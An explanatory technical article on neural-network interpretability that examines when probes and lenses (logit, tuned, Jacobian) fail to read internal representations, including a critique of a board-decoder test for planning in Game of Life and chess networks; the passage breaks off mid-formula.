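# When a decoder cannot read a neural network's internal representations, and how to tell

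## Probes, decoders and what makes a representation unreadable

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a position in a board game, into an output, such as the next word or a move. Along the way it computes many intermediate numbers, and nobody assigns them meanings in advance. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers represent. A common tool is a *decoder*, a function that takes the intermediate numbers and returns something a person can read, such as a board position, a word, or a yes or no.

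When a decoder returns the right board for position after position, it is reasonable to conclude that the network's internal numbers encode the board. A decoder that returns nonsense is harder to interpret, because the network may never have worked out the board, or may hold it in a form that this decoder cannot read. Some researchers look inside networks for signs of planning because they want to know what goal a plan serves before they trust the system that made it. They need to distinguish a network that has no plan from one whose plan the decoder cannot read.

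### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network computes in stages called *layers*. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, computes weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple fixed function to each sum, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the output suits the task. The list of numbers a layer computes for a given input is its *activation*, or hidden state. A language model computes one such list per layer for each *token*, which is a word or piece of a word in the text.

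A list of numbers is a *vector*, which can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A *direction* in that space defines a weighted sum, in which each entry is multiplied by a fixed weight and the results are added. The total is how far the point lies along the direction. The most obvious directions are those that correspond to single entries. A *basis* is a full set of directions for describing the space, and the same point has different coordinates in different bases, as a town has different grid references on two maps with different norths.

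Whether a network favours a particular basis depends on the part of the network. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find a favoured basis inside the blocks that apply a nonlinear function to each entry separately, so individual entries there can be meaningful. By contrast, no operation singles out individual entries of a language model's *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its result, so a concept can lie along any direction in it.

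A function is *linear* if it consists only of weighted sums, and nonlinear otherwise. By custom, a linear function may also add a constant, though strictly that makes it *affine*. A nonlinear decoder can find information that a linear one misses. For example, suppose two entries of an activation are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the decoder must determine whether they are equal. Their product is +1 if they are equal and −1 if they are not, but every weighted sum of them has zero correlation with the answer.

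### Three designs and their assumptions

The most direct design is the *probe*, a small model that learns to predict a chosen property from the activations of one layer while the network itself stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. At each layer *k* they took the activation *h*ₖ and fitted a separate linear classifier,

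*f*ₖ(*h*ₖ) = softmax(*W h*ₖ + *b*),

where the probe learns the weights *W* and constants *b* from labelled examples, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. They tried this on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of its predictions wrong. The error was 94% after the first of sixteen blocks of layers and 31% after the last.

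Such a probe assumes nothing about how other layers encode the property, but it does assume that it can read the code at its own layer. A linear probe assumes that the property occupies a linear subspace, meaning one or a few directions, as Davies and Khakzar (2024) explain in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, assumes less. But they also report a standing concern that, given enough data, an expressive probe may learn the task by itself, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the network. Some researchers therefore train both kinds. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) trains both to decode object positions, and treats a large gap in performance between them as a sign of a nonlinear code.

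Training a probe requires labels, which give the true value of the property for every training example. Nobody has these labels for a plan, because the future states that a network considers are what the researcher hopes to discover. *Visualizing neural network planning* (Wichers, Tao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a *carried-over decoder*, which is trained on the encoding of the current state near the input, where the truth is available, and then applied to deeper layers. *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* (Wichers, Tao and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method in a recurrent network, which applies the same layers repeatedly. There, the decoder from the end of the network is run on the intermediate steps.

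Using a decoder trained on one layer to read a deeper layer requires a much stronger assumption than a probe does, because the deeper layer must represent its states in the same format as the first. *Visualizing neural network planning* hypothesizes that this holds. The method found no consistent plans in a chess network, which the paper says could mean either that the network did no search or that the technique missed it.

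A language model already contains a decoder of its own. Its last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix *W*ᵤ, which converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies the same matrix to an earlier layer ℓ,

scores = *W*ᵤ *h*ℓ,

and so shows which token the model would favour if it stopped there. Methods that read intermediate activations through the output layer in this way, with or without a correction, go by the name of *lenses*. The plain version needs neither labels nor training. It takes for granted, as Barez and colleagues point out, that the hidden state is already in the format that the output layer expects, and intermediate layers may organise their contents quite differently.

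*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) estimates how much accuracy is lost by making this assumption. It trains a small nonlinear network that adds a correction to the activation before the output layer reads it, then compares the accuracy with and without the correction. The difference, which the paper calls the *probe gap*, is meant to measure information that is present at the layer but not aligned with the output. The gap may overstate this information, because the correction is effectively a nonlinear probe and may do some of the computation that the network has yet to do.

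### Missing, unreadable and unused

It is tempting to define a missing variable as one about which the activations contain no information. That definition turns out to be nearly useless. A full list of the moves in a game fixes the position on the board, so a layer that merely copied the list would contain the position in the strict sense, and a decoder able to replay the game would recover it. Information theory makes the same point in general. Write *x* for the input, *h* for an activation computed from it, *v* for the variable of interest, and *I* for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity narrows down another. Then

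*I*(*v*; *h*) ≤ *I*(*v*; *x*).

A layer cannot contain more information about the variable than the input does. Yet in ResNet-50 the probe's error fell steadily with depth. The pixels already determined the category, and the layers made it easier for the probe to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the raw code of an image file. The code holds more information, but only the photograph lets a person recognise the lion in time to survive.

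The useful definitions therefore take the input as their yardstick. A variable is *missing* if the activations do not make it available more easily than the input does. It is *unreadable* if the activations do make it available, but not to the decoder in use. Unreadability is thus a relation between an encoding and a decoder, and a variable that one decoder cannot read may be plain to another. ("More easily" needs a measure, and researchers have proposed several, based on how complex a decoder must be or how much data it needs.)

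A variable is *unused* if a decoder can read it but it has no effect on the network's output. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers never use. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separating a representation's formation (the step from input to activation) from its use (the step from activation to output). Decoders provide evidence only about formation. To study use, a researcher has to change the activation and measure the effect on the output.

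A decoder may perform no better than guessing either because the network doesn't encode the variable or because the decoder can't read it. For this reason, Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing. The usual safeguards do little to help because they were developed to address the opposite error, a false positive. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) observes that control tasks, which test how well a probe can learn random labels, check whether a positive finding is trustworthy. They don't establish when a negative finding is informative.

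Further evidence can sometimes settle, or nearly settle, whether a network has lost information or a decoder is failing to read it. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) examines Cloe, a language model whose weights take only three values. Its makers had converted it from a full-precision "teacher", and after the conversion it failed some benchmarks. To test whether the knowledge was gone or the output layer had merely lost access to it, the researchers trained a linear probe on the final layer with 8,000 examples. They tested the probe on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a four-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. The probe scored 26.19% on Cloe and 43.76% on the teacher, close to the 44.72% that the teacher achieved with its own answers. In an earlier trial on artificial activations, the probe had scored 100% where the answer was present in linear form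 and at chance where it was absent.

The results suggest that a linear decoder can recover little of the specialist knowledge from Cloe's final layer. The authors go further and conclude that the knowledge is substantially absent from Cloe's activations. The teacher's score and the artificial trial make a faulty probe unlikely, and the probe's failure on Cloe is evidence that a badly adjusted output layer was not the whole problem. But the artificial signal was linear, like the probe, so the trial could not show whether the probe would miss knowledge encoded nonlinearly.

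### A signal behind a rotation

A decoder can fail completely even when the network has lost no information, as an example with two numbers shows. Suppose a network's activation has two entries, the first storing a signal *s* and the second an independent quantity *n*, both with mean zero and the same variance. A decoder that has learned to read *s* from this network returns the first entry and ignores the second.

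Another network stores the same two quantities rotated by an angle θ. Its entries are

*b*₁ = *s* cos θ − *n* sin θ
*b*₂ = *s* sin θ + *n* cos θ.

The old decoder still returns the first entry, *b*₁. Because *s* and *n* are independent and have equal variance, *b*₁ has the same variance as *s*, and its correlation with *s* is cos θ. A decoder refitted to this network learns to compute *b*₁ cos θ + *b*₂ sin θ. This equals *s*, because the terms in *n* cancel and the terms in *s* add up to *s*(cos² θ + sin² θ). For example, with *s* = 2, *n* = 1 and a rotation of 60 degrees, the entries are about 0.13 and 2.23, so the old decoder returns 0.13 and the refitted one returns 2.

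| Rotation | Old decoder: correlation with *s* | Old decoder: correct guesses of the sign of *s* | Refitted decoder: correlation with *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 83% | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 67% | 1.00 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 50% | 1.00 |

(The guesses of the sign assume that both quantities follow a bell curve.) At 90 degrees the old decoder returns −*n*, which is unrelated to *s*. Its correlation with *s* would also be zero in a network that never computed *s* and stores *n* alongside another irrelevant number, so its score doesn't distinguish the two networks. Refitting would distinguish them, because it raises the correlation to 1 in the rotated network and leaves it at 0 in the other. But refitting requires the true values of *s*, and the old decoder was reused because those values weren't available.

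The old decoder does worse if the unrelated quantity varies more than the signal. When *n* has three times the standard deviation of *s*, a rotation of 30 degrees lowers the correlation to 0.5. This may well be common. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that a variable can be perfectly accessible to a linear probe while accounting for only a small share of the variance in the activations. The old decoder also does worse as the number of dimensions grows. In two dimensions, a random rotation often leaves a fair part of the signal readable, but in *d* dimensions the typical cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is about 1/√*d*, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions.

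The rotation need not change the network's behaviour. If the next layer multiplies the original activation by a matrix *W*, the rotated network can use *W* combined with the reverse rotation, and every later number comes out the same. In the other direction, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that, under certain technical assumptions, language models that behave equivalently have hidden activations that differ by an invertible affine transformation. Such a transformation may rotate, stretch, skew or shift the space, but it can always be reversed. The theorem does not guarantee that such a simple map connects two models that behave differently, or two layers of the same model.

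### Other kinds of mismatch

A change of basis is the mildest way for an encoding to defeat a linear decoder, because refitting the decoder's weights fixes the problem. Refitting does not help when the code is nonlinear. For example, if the code stores information in whether two entries agree, no weighted sum of those entries tracks their agreement. Reading such a code requires a decoder from a larger family, but that decoder may compute the answer itself rather than read it from the representation.

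The encoding may also use different variables from the ones the researcher has in mind. Lee and colleagues recount a well-known case from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75% accurate, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% in a middle layer. A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and it is black's turn, or if it belongs to the opponent and it is white's turn. A weighted sum of ownership and turn cannot express that rule. A researcher who probed only for colour would therefore have diagnosed a nonlinear code, even though the network encodes ownership linearly.

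Sometimes a network represents its plan as something other than board states. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It stores its plan in particular channels of the hidden state. Each channel corresponds to a direction of movement, and a high value at a location means that a box reaching that location will be pushed in that direction. A decoder designed to output complete future boards would be mismatched to this plan, which consists of directions attached to locations.

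## A board decoder applied to hidden layers: Game of Life and chess

In *Visualizing neural network planning*, posted on the Alignment Forum on 9 May 2024, Nevan Wichers, Victor Tao, Fazl Barez and Riccardo Volpato tested a decoder that outputs complete boards. They wanted to detect internal planning, where a network searches through possible future states and selects those that best satisfy a goal.

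The method reuses one layer's decoder on other layers, so, like the logit lens, it depends on the layers sharing a format. The hypothesis was that deeper layers encode future boards the same way the first layer encodes the current one.

The authors expected that the format might change slightly between layers, so they added a second training signal, borrowed from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell real examples from generated ones, and a generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator classifies as real. The decoder was the generator, and this *GAN loss* pushed its outputs for activations from deeper layers towards realistic boards.

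### Counting cells in the Game of Life

The first test used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. All cells update at once, each according to the number *S* of living cells among its eight neighbours. At the next step, a cell with *S* = 3 is alive, a cell with *S* = 2 is unchanged, and any other cell is dead (Cornu and Hilhorst, 2018, *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life*).

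Life involves no choices and therefore no planning. It was used because a network that has to predict something about a later board will probably work out the boards in between, which are known. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) shows that this is at least a natural solution, although training may not find it. A network with 25 weights can compute one step of Life, and *n* stacked copies can compute *n* steps, each passing a complete board to the next.

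The network had three parts: an encoder that turned the first board into an activation, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) that updated the activation several times, and a counting network that used the last activation to output the number of living cells on the final board. Training the network to output only this number was less likely to make it represent the boards than training it to output the final board.

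The authors trained the decoder separately to reconstruct the first board from the encoder's output, with an added GAN loss, and never showed it which later board was correct. They then applied it to the LSTM's output at each step and measured the correlation between the decoded boards and the true ones. They left out the first board, on which the decoder had trained, but included the final one.

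| Life steps | Mean correlation with 2 LSTM steps | Mean correlation with 3 LSTM steps | Mean correlation with 4 LSTM steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.79 (8 runs) | 0.81 (5 runs) | 0.73 (9 runs) |
| Three | 0.93 (7 runs) | 0.76 (8 runs) | 0.76 (4 runs) |
| Four | not reported | 0.86 (3 runs) | not reported |

The average correlation over all 44 runs is 0.80. If 30% of the cells are alive on both the true and decoded boards, that corresponds to about one wrong cell in twelve. In one example with a correlation of 0.87, two successive LSTM outputs decoded to something close to the second Life board, and the last output matched the final board less well. The LSTM seems to have used two of its steps for one step of the game.

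When the number of LSTM steps differed from the number of Life steps, the authors had to choose which true board to compare with each decoded one, and they do not explain how. If they took the best match, that alone would raise the correlations. It might also explain why the two highest correlations come from the configurations with fewer LSTM steps than Life steps. In those configurations, the network had to fit more of the game into each step, but each decoded board had more true boards to match. The pattern may also be noise, since each configuration had only three to nine runs and the authors report no measure of spread.

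### The missing baseline

A correlation of 0.80 with a later board means little if the first board already resembles that later board as closely. If the LSTM passed its input along unchanged, the decoder would return the first board at every step, because that is what it learned to do. The natural baseline is the score of such a network, which the paper does not report.

For random boards it is possible to calculate the baseline for the first step. Let each cell be alive with probability *p*, independently of the others. A living cell survives with two or three living neighbours, while a dead cell comes alive only with three. Being alive now therefore raises a cell's chance of being alive next by exactly P(*S* = 2). It follows that the correlation between the first and second boards is

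*r* = P(*S* = 2) · √[ *p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)) ],

where *q* = P(*S* = 3) + *p* · P(*S* = 2) is the expected share of living cells on the second board. If half the cells start alive, P(*S* = 2) is 28/256, *q* is 0.27 and *r* is only 0.12. If three in ten start alive, *r* is 0.29. Against baselines like these, correlations of 0.73 to 0.93 would be strong evidence that the decoder was reading later boards.

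The baseline is quite different for boards on which the game has already run for a long time. Cornu and Hilhorst describe how a random board eventually settles into small separate objects. Some are static, and nearly all the rest repeat every two steps. Copying a settled board therefore predicts the board one step later mostly correctly and the board two steps later almost perfectly, so a network that only copies its input would score close to 1.

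How much the reported correlations mean thus depends on how the authors drew their first boards, which the post doesn't describe. In a companion paper for an ICML 2024 workshop, Wichers and colleagues drew the cells at random but sometimes ran the rules first to get more interesting patterns. If they did the same for the post, the right baseline is probably higher than the figures for purely random boards, but it's impossible to say by how much.

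A later project suggests how hard it can be to beat a prediction of no change. In 2026 Maxwell Koegler released themantralab's *Game of Life autoencoder*, a self-published model that compresses Life boards and reconstructs them almost exactly. He also trained a predictor to advance the compressed code one step at a time, but it did worse than the no-change prediction at every horizon he tried.

### A shared format, encouraged by training

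The authors also trained the counting network to count the living cells on the first board, directly from the encoder's output, to encourage the model to represent the first and last boards in the same way. Because the same weights had to count cells in both activations, the number of living cells had to be readable in the same way from each. This only partly constrains the representation, because a count doesn't depend on where the cells are. The LSTM's repeated weights also encourage a shared representation, since each step takes the previous step's output as its input.

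The experiment therefore made the hypothesis more likely to hold in the network used to test it. That is reasonable for a proof of concept. It shows that the decoder can work when training favours a shared format, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary networks have one.

The companion paper measures how much such choices matter, although in a slightly different design. Its network had to output the final Life board, and the decoder was part of the network and learned from that board. In most runs, an *autoencoder loss* also trained the encoder and decoder to reproduce the first board. Wichers and colleagues counted a decoded board as a match if at least 95% of its cells agreed with a true intermediate board. A score of 1 normally meant that every intermediate board had a match.

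With three steps of Life and three of the network, the mean score was 0.99. It was 0.56 without the autoencoder loss and 0.40 when the steps did not share weights. All the networks in this comparison predicted the final board with 99% accuracy on their training data, so a failure to learn the task does not explain the lower scores.

The lower scores could mean that the altered networks still computed every intermediate board but stored it in a format the decoder couldn't read, or that they reached the final board by another route. Refitting the decoder at each step would help to tell these apart, and this is convenient to try in Life because running the rules supplies the true boards. The authors report no such test.

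The decoded boards offer some evidence that networks with as many steps as the game work through it in order. Across 15 networks trained on three steps of Life, the decoded second board reached 98% accuracy an average of 5,533 training steps before the final board did, and the third reached it 2,773 steps before. Training did not reward the networks for getting these two boards right. The authors conclude that the network learns them first because predicting the last board depends on them.

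### What the GAN loss adds

In the post, many decoded cells came out somewhere between alive and dead without the GAN loss. In the companion paper, the adversarial training changed only the decoder. It raised the mean score from 0.15 to 0.71 for three Life steps and two network steps.

The activations were the same before and after, so the improvement came entirely from the change in the decoder. In those runs, the activations apparently already contained much of the information about the intermediate boards, but the original decoder could not read it, unless the retrained decoder had learned to compute part of the game itself. In networks trained without the autoencoder loss, adversarial training made almost no difference (0.44 before and 0.43 after), which fits the idea that it can correct a small mismatch of format but not a large one.

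Because the loss rewards realistic boards, the decoder may produce them whatever the activation contains. Wichers and colleagues note that the loss trains the decoder only to produce something that looks like a Life board, not the correct board. In Life, decoded boards can be checked against the true ones, since an invented board is unlikely to match the board the rules produce, but a chess plan has no true board to compare with.

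Image researchers have run into the same problem. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a guide to generating pictures of what a network's units respond to, warns that when a learned model of realistic images is used, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from that model. The mistake could be dangerous in medicine, where *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) argues that a network trained to match a collection of scans may add or remove signs of disease if the collection has too many or too few sick patients.

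### The chess network

The second test used an existing network of the AlphaZero type, with its weights unchanged. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, called the *policy*, and an estimate of the position's *value*. During play, a separate search program calls the network many times. The test was meant to detect a different kind of search, inside the network itself, as it evaluates a single position.

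The researchers trained the decoder at two points. After the first convolutional layer, it had to output the current board. At the last layer shared by the policy and value calculations, it had to output the board after the network's move. They then applied the decoder to the layers in between, hoping to see positions that the network was evaluating.

The decoded boards showed no consistent pattern of valid moves. Without the GAN loss, the decoder often returned something like the current board with pieces added or removed, apparently at random. In one example, a rook vanished and a queen appeared. Some layers decoded to valid queen moves, but not reliably, and adding the GAN loss made no noticeable difference. The paper gives examples but no counts, so we can't tell how many positions were examined or how often a valid move appeared.

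The boards that resembled the input suggest that the decoder could still read much of the current position in deeper layers. They don't show that it could have read a future position there, since a network may well store the two in different formats.

The queen moves are weaker evidence than they seem. On an otherwise empty board, a queen can reach 21 to 27 of the other 63 squares, so a decoder that moved the queen to a random square would produce a valid-looking move 33 to 43% of the time. For a knight, which can reach two to eight squares, the figure is 3 to 13%. In a real game, other pieces block some moves and lower these percentages, but a random error is still more likely to look like a legal move if it involves the queen. Representing where the queen can go would also help a network that has to give every move a probability, even if it never looks beyond the next move.

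What the chess test lacks is an estimate of how often the decoder would produce a convincing board by accident. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the general point as a ratio,

Λ = P(*C* | *T*) / P(*C* | not *T*),

where *C* means that an output looks convincing and *T* means that it is what it claims to be. Here *T* would mean that the network really represented the decoded board. If the decoder produced valid moves for 30% of the activations that held such a board and for 25% of those that didn't, Λ would be 1.2, and seeing a valid move should hardly change anyone's mind.

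One way to estimate the lower figure is to give the decoder activations with the relevant information destroyed. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, did this with a system that uses brain scans to generate pictures of what a person is looking at. They shuffled the values at each point in the scans across the pictures, removing the information about any particular picture. The system still produced convincing results when they generated five images and kept the one most similar to the original. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) explains that, as the output depends less on the brain signal, a strong image generator defaults to a typical picture of the category it has inferred, which looks just as realistic.

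The same control would be easy to run on the chess decoder by shuffling each entry of a layer's activations across many positions, decoding the results, and counting the valid moves. How examples are selected also matters, because someone who looks through many layers and positions for a valid move will eventually find one.

### What the failure in chess can mean

The authors lean towards the explanation that the network searches and the decoder missed it, rather than that the network doesn't search. They think networks probably plan with something more abstract than full boards, such as an intention to attack on the kingside. That is plausible, but the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer it, because the decoder would also have failed if the network planned with complete boards in a different format.

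Other work on chess networks makes it unlikely that the intermediate layers held no useful information. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes for a wide range of human chess concepts, with a separate probe for each concept at each block of AlphaZero's network. They could predict many of the concepts more accurately from the activations than from the network's input, so by the definition used here those concepts were not missing. With a second method, which breaks activations into components without using labels, they found some components related to the choice of move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports internal representations of future moves in Leela Chess Zero, a different chess network. None of this proves that the network in the post was planning, but it means that a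 board decoder can fail on layers that hold a good deal of information about chess.

Nor does the success in Life tell us which explanation is right, because almost everything changed between the two experiments.

| | Game of Life | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Count the living cells on a later board | Choose a move and evaluate the position |
| Weights | The same at every LSTM step | Different in each layer |
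| Pressure towards a shared format | Counting network also trained on the encoder's output | None added |
| Decoder's training boards | The first board | The current board and the board after the chosen move |
| True intermediate boards | Known | Unknown |

The chess network was also larger, and it had finished training before the decoder existed. In the companion paper's Life networks, removing the shared weights cut the decoder's score to 0.40, and removing the autoencoder loss cut it to 0.56. The chess network had neither, so the decoder might well have failed on chess even if the network had worked through complete future boards at every layer.

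A more informative experiment would change one thing at a time. For example, researchers could train an ordinary layered network on Life, with separate weights in each layer and no pressure towards a shared format, then apply the decoder as in chess. Since the true boards would still be available, they could also fit a new decoder at every layer and compare it with the original. If the new decoders recovered the boards and the original did not, the problem would be the carried-over decoder, and its failure in chess would provide very little evidence about planning.

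## How the encoding changes from layer to layer

The chess decoder failed on layers whose format nobody knew. This problem is easier to study in language models, because each one has its own decoder, the output matrix *W*ᵤ, which is sure to work at the last layer. Researchers have applied this decoder to earlier layers to see where it stops working, and have then tried to make it work there.

### The logit lens, step by step

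Each layer of a language model computes an update and adds it to the residual stream:

*h*ℓ₊₁ = *h*ℓ + *F*ℓ(*h*ℓ).

The final activation is therefore the activation at layer ℓ plus all the later updates. The model rescales this sum to a standard size, an operation called normalization, and multiplies it by the output matrix:

scores = *W*ᵤ norm(*h*ℓ + later updates).

The logit lens deletes the later updates:

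scores = *W*ᵤ norm(*h*ℓ).

(The earlier formula omitted the normalization for simplicity.) Training fitted *W*ᵤ only to activations at the end of the network, so at any other layer the logit lens is a decoder carried over from the end. It may still work because the layers add to a shared total. If each layer only refines a running guess at the next token, an early activation approximates the final one in the same coordinates.

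The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that it worked reasonably well on GPT-2, where the decoded guesses moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer. It was much less dependable on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got no sensible predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. At more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top decoded token was often the one the model had just read, rather than a plausible next one.

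Even where the lens gave sensible words, it favoured some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over many positions, did the same for the model's final probabilities, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages, which is zero when they are identical. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens's average probability for a token the model uses was typically 16 to 32 times too low. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ about 75-fold in size, are only 0.0068 bits apart.

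### Representation drift and the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues attribute decoding failures to several differences between layers. The later updates do not average to zero, so omitting them shifts the activation away from the activations the output matrix was trained to decode. A few entries of the residual stream also have enormous variance, and they are spread unevenly across layers. In Pythia 12B, two such outliers appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance, which measures how much entries vary individually and together. With the outliers removed, the covariance still drifts smoothly, so layers further apart have less similar covariances. It often changes sharply at the last layer, the one the output matrix was trained to decode.

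The *tuned lens* tries to correct for this *representation drift* with a learned affine map, called a translator, for each layer:

scores = *W*ᵤ norm(*A*ℓ *h*ℓ + *b*ℓ).

The constants *b*ℓ stand in for the average of the deleted updates. The matrix *A*ℓ can rotate, stretch and mix the entries, so in the earlier example of a signal behind a rotation it could undo the rotation completely. Training leaves the model fixed and adjusts *A*ℓ and *b*ℓ to minimize the average of

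KL(model's final probabilities ‖ lens's probabilities at layer ℓ).

The translators are trained to match the model's own output, so nobody has to label anything. Belrose and colleagues used about 65 million tokens and could train a full set of translators in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens, and with much less bias, on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B. It also found plausible continuations in the early layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens had found none, and gave a more believable picture of how predictions develop. The researchers recorded how many layers Pythia 12B needed before its top answer stopped changing, expecting questions that took longer to learn in training to need more layers. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation between learning time and layers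 needed was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens did better on eight of the eleven tasks they compared.

Researchers can also test a carried-over decoder directly by using one layer's translator on another layer. In Pythia 12B, accuracy fell only slightly between neighbouring layers and fell further as the covariances diverged (the rank correlation between the loss of accuracy and the similarity of the covariances was −0.78). Changes in covariance therefore predict where an old decoder will fail, but a decoder can also fail when the covariance stays the same, as it does at every angle in the rotation example.

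### A correction that anticipates the answer

A weakness of the tuned lens is that its training rewards each translator for predicting the model's final output from whatever information the layer holds, whether or not the model has computed the answer by then. Belrose and colleagues correctly note that using the model's own output as the target doesn't reward the lens for learning facts the model doesn't know, but the lens can still predict an answer at an earlier layer than the one where the model computes it.

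Suppose an activation contains an entry *x* that is +1 or −1. Later layers compute the answer *y* by copying a different quantity, *z*, from an earlier word in the text, and *x* and *z* agree 90% of the time. A lens trained by least squares to predict *y* from *x* gives *x* a weight of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The lens therefore uses *x* to predict *y*, even though changing *x* would have no effect on *y*.

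Later comparisons suggest that this happens in real models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested lenses on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One prompt required the model to think of Mars to answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, and Mars was never its top readout. In the first third of the network, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constants *b*ℓ, which are the same for every input. In those layers, it predicted common outputs and largely ignored the activation.

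A learned map can also make meaningless input look meaningful. Belrose and colleagues used both lenses to list the tokens that various weights in a small Pythia model promote, and scored how similar in meaning the listed tokens were. They then shuffled the weights, which should have removed any meaning. The tuned lens scored between 0.12 and 0.15 on the shuffled weights, higher than the logit lens scored on the real weights in seven of eight comparisons. The tuned lens scored even higher on the real weights, but anyone who looked only at its token lists would have overestimated how much they had found.

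### The Jacobian lens

Much of the later work uses derivatives, which measure how the output changes when an activation changes. A *Jacobian* is a table of derivatives that records how far each entry of the final activation moves when each entry of an earlier activation is nudged on its own. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, altered the gradient calculation so that one Jacobian reproduces a model's prediction almost exactly, in models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. But each Jacobian is valid for only one input, so it cannot serve as a general-purpose decoder.

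The *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, gives up that exactness and averages over many inputs. Write *h*ℓ,ₜ for the activation at layer ℓ and text position *t*, and *z*ₜ′ for the final activation at position *t*′. For each layer they compute

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*z*ₜ′ / ∂*h*ℓ,ₜ

over a thousand prompts, all positions *t*, and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards. The result is one matrix per layer, which carries an activation into the coordinates of the final layer, where the output matrix can read it:

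probabilities = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ℓ *h*ℓ)).

Replacing *J*ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. In the example with *x* and *z*, the derivative of the answer with respect to *x* is zero, so the lens that uses *J*ℓ would not decode the answer from *x*. Averaging across prompts removes the special role a concept may have in one prompt and keeps only its general tendency to make the model say a certain word, now or later.

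Each token thus has its own direction at each layer, a row of *W*ᵤ *J*ℓ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes it as the direction in which a small change raises the token's score the most, on average over contexts. Other researchers use these directions to interpret vectors obtained in other ways. For example, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses them to list the words that a persona vector disposes a model to say.

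The prompt about Mars illustrates how the three lenses differ:

| Lens | Correction before the output matrix | Top readouts on the Mars prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Fragments of words before 58% of depth, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | Affine map trained to match the final output | "red" from 38% of depth |
| Jacobian lens | Average derivative of the final activation | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

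The Jacobian lens also picked up concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude read the raw amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the lens showed words for what the protein does, while the logit lens gave mostly noise. For the prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the readout first, then 42, then 49, which is the order in which they are calculated.

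For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that the model never writes, and checked how highly each lens ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on two, including two-step factual questions, and substantially on the rest. The tuned lens did worst, and recovered almost nothing on the set about planning rhymes. When the task was instead to predict the model's next token, the tuned lens did best and the Jacobian lens did worst. A lens that predicts the output well may therefore be poor at revealing the steps that lead to it.

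### Testing whether the model uses what the lens reads

A readable word may still be unused. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the activation. They put the directions for the two words side by side in a matrix *V*, computed how much of each the activation contained, *c* = *V*⁺*h* (where *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which solves for these amounts), and swapped the two numbers:

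*h*(new) = *h* + *V*(swap(*c*) − *c*).

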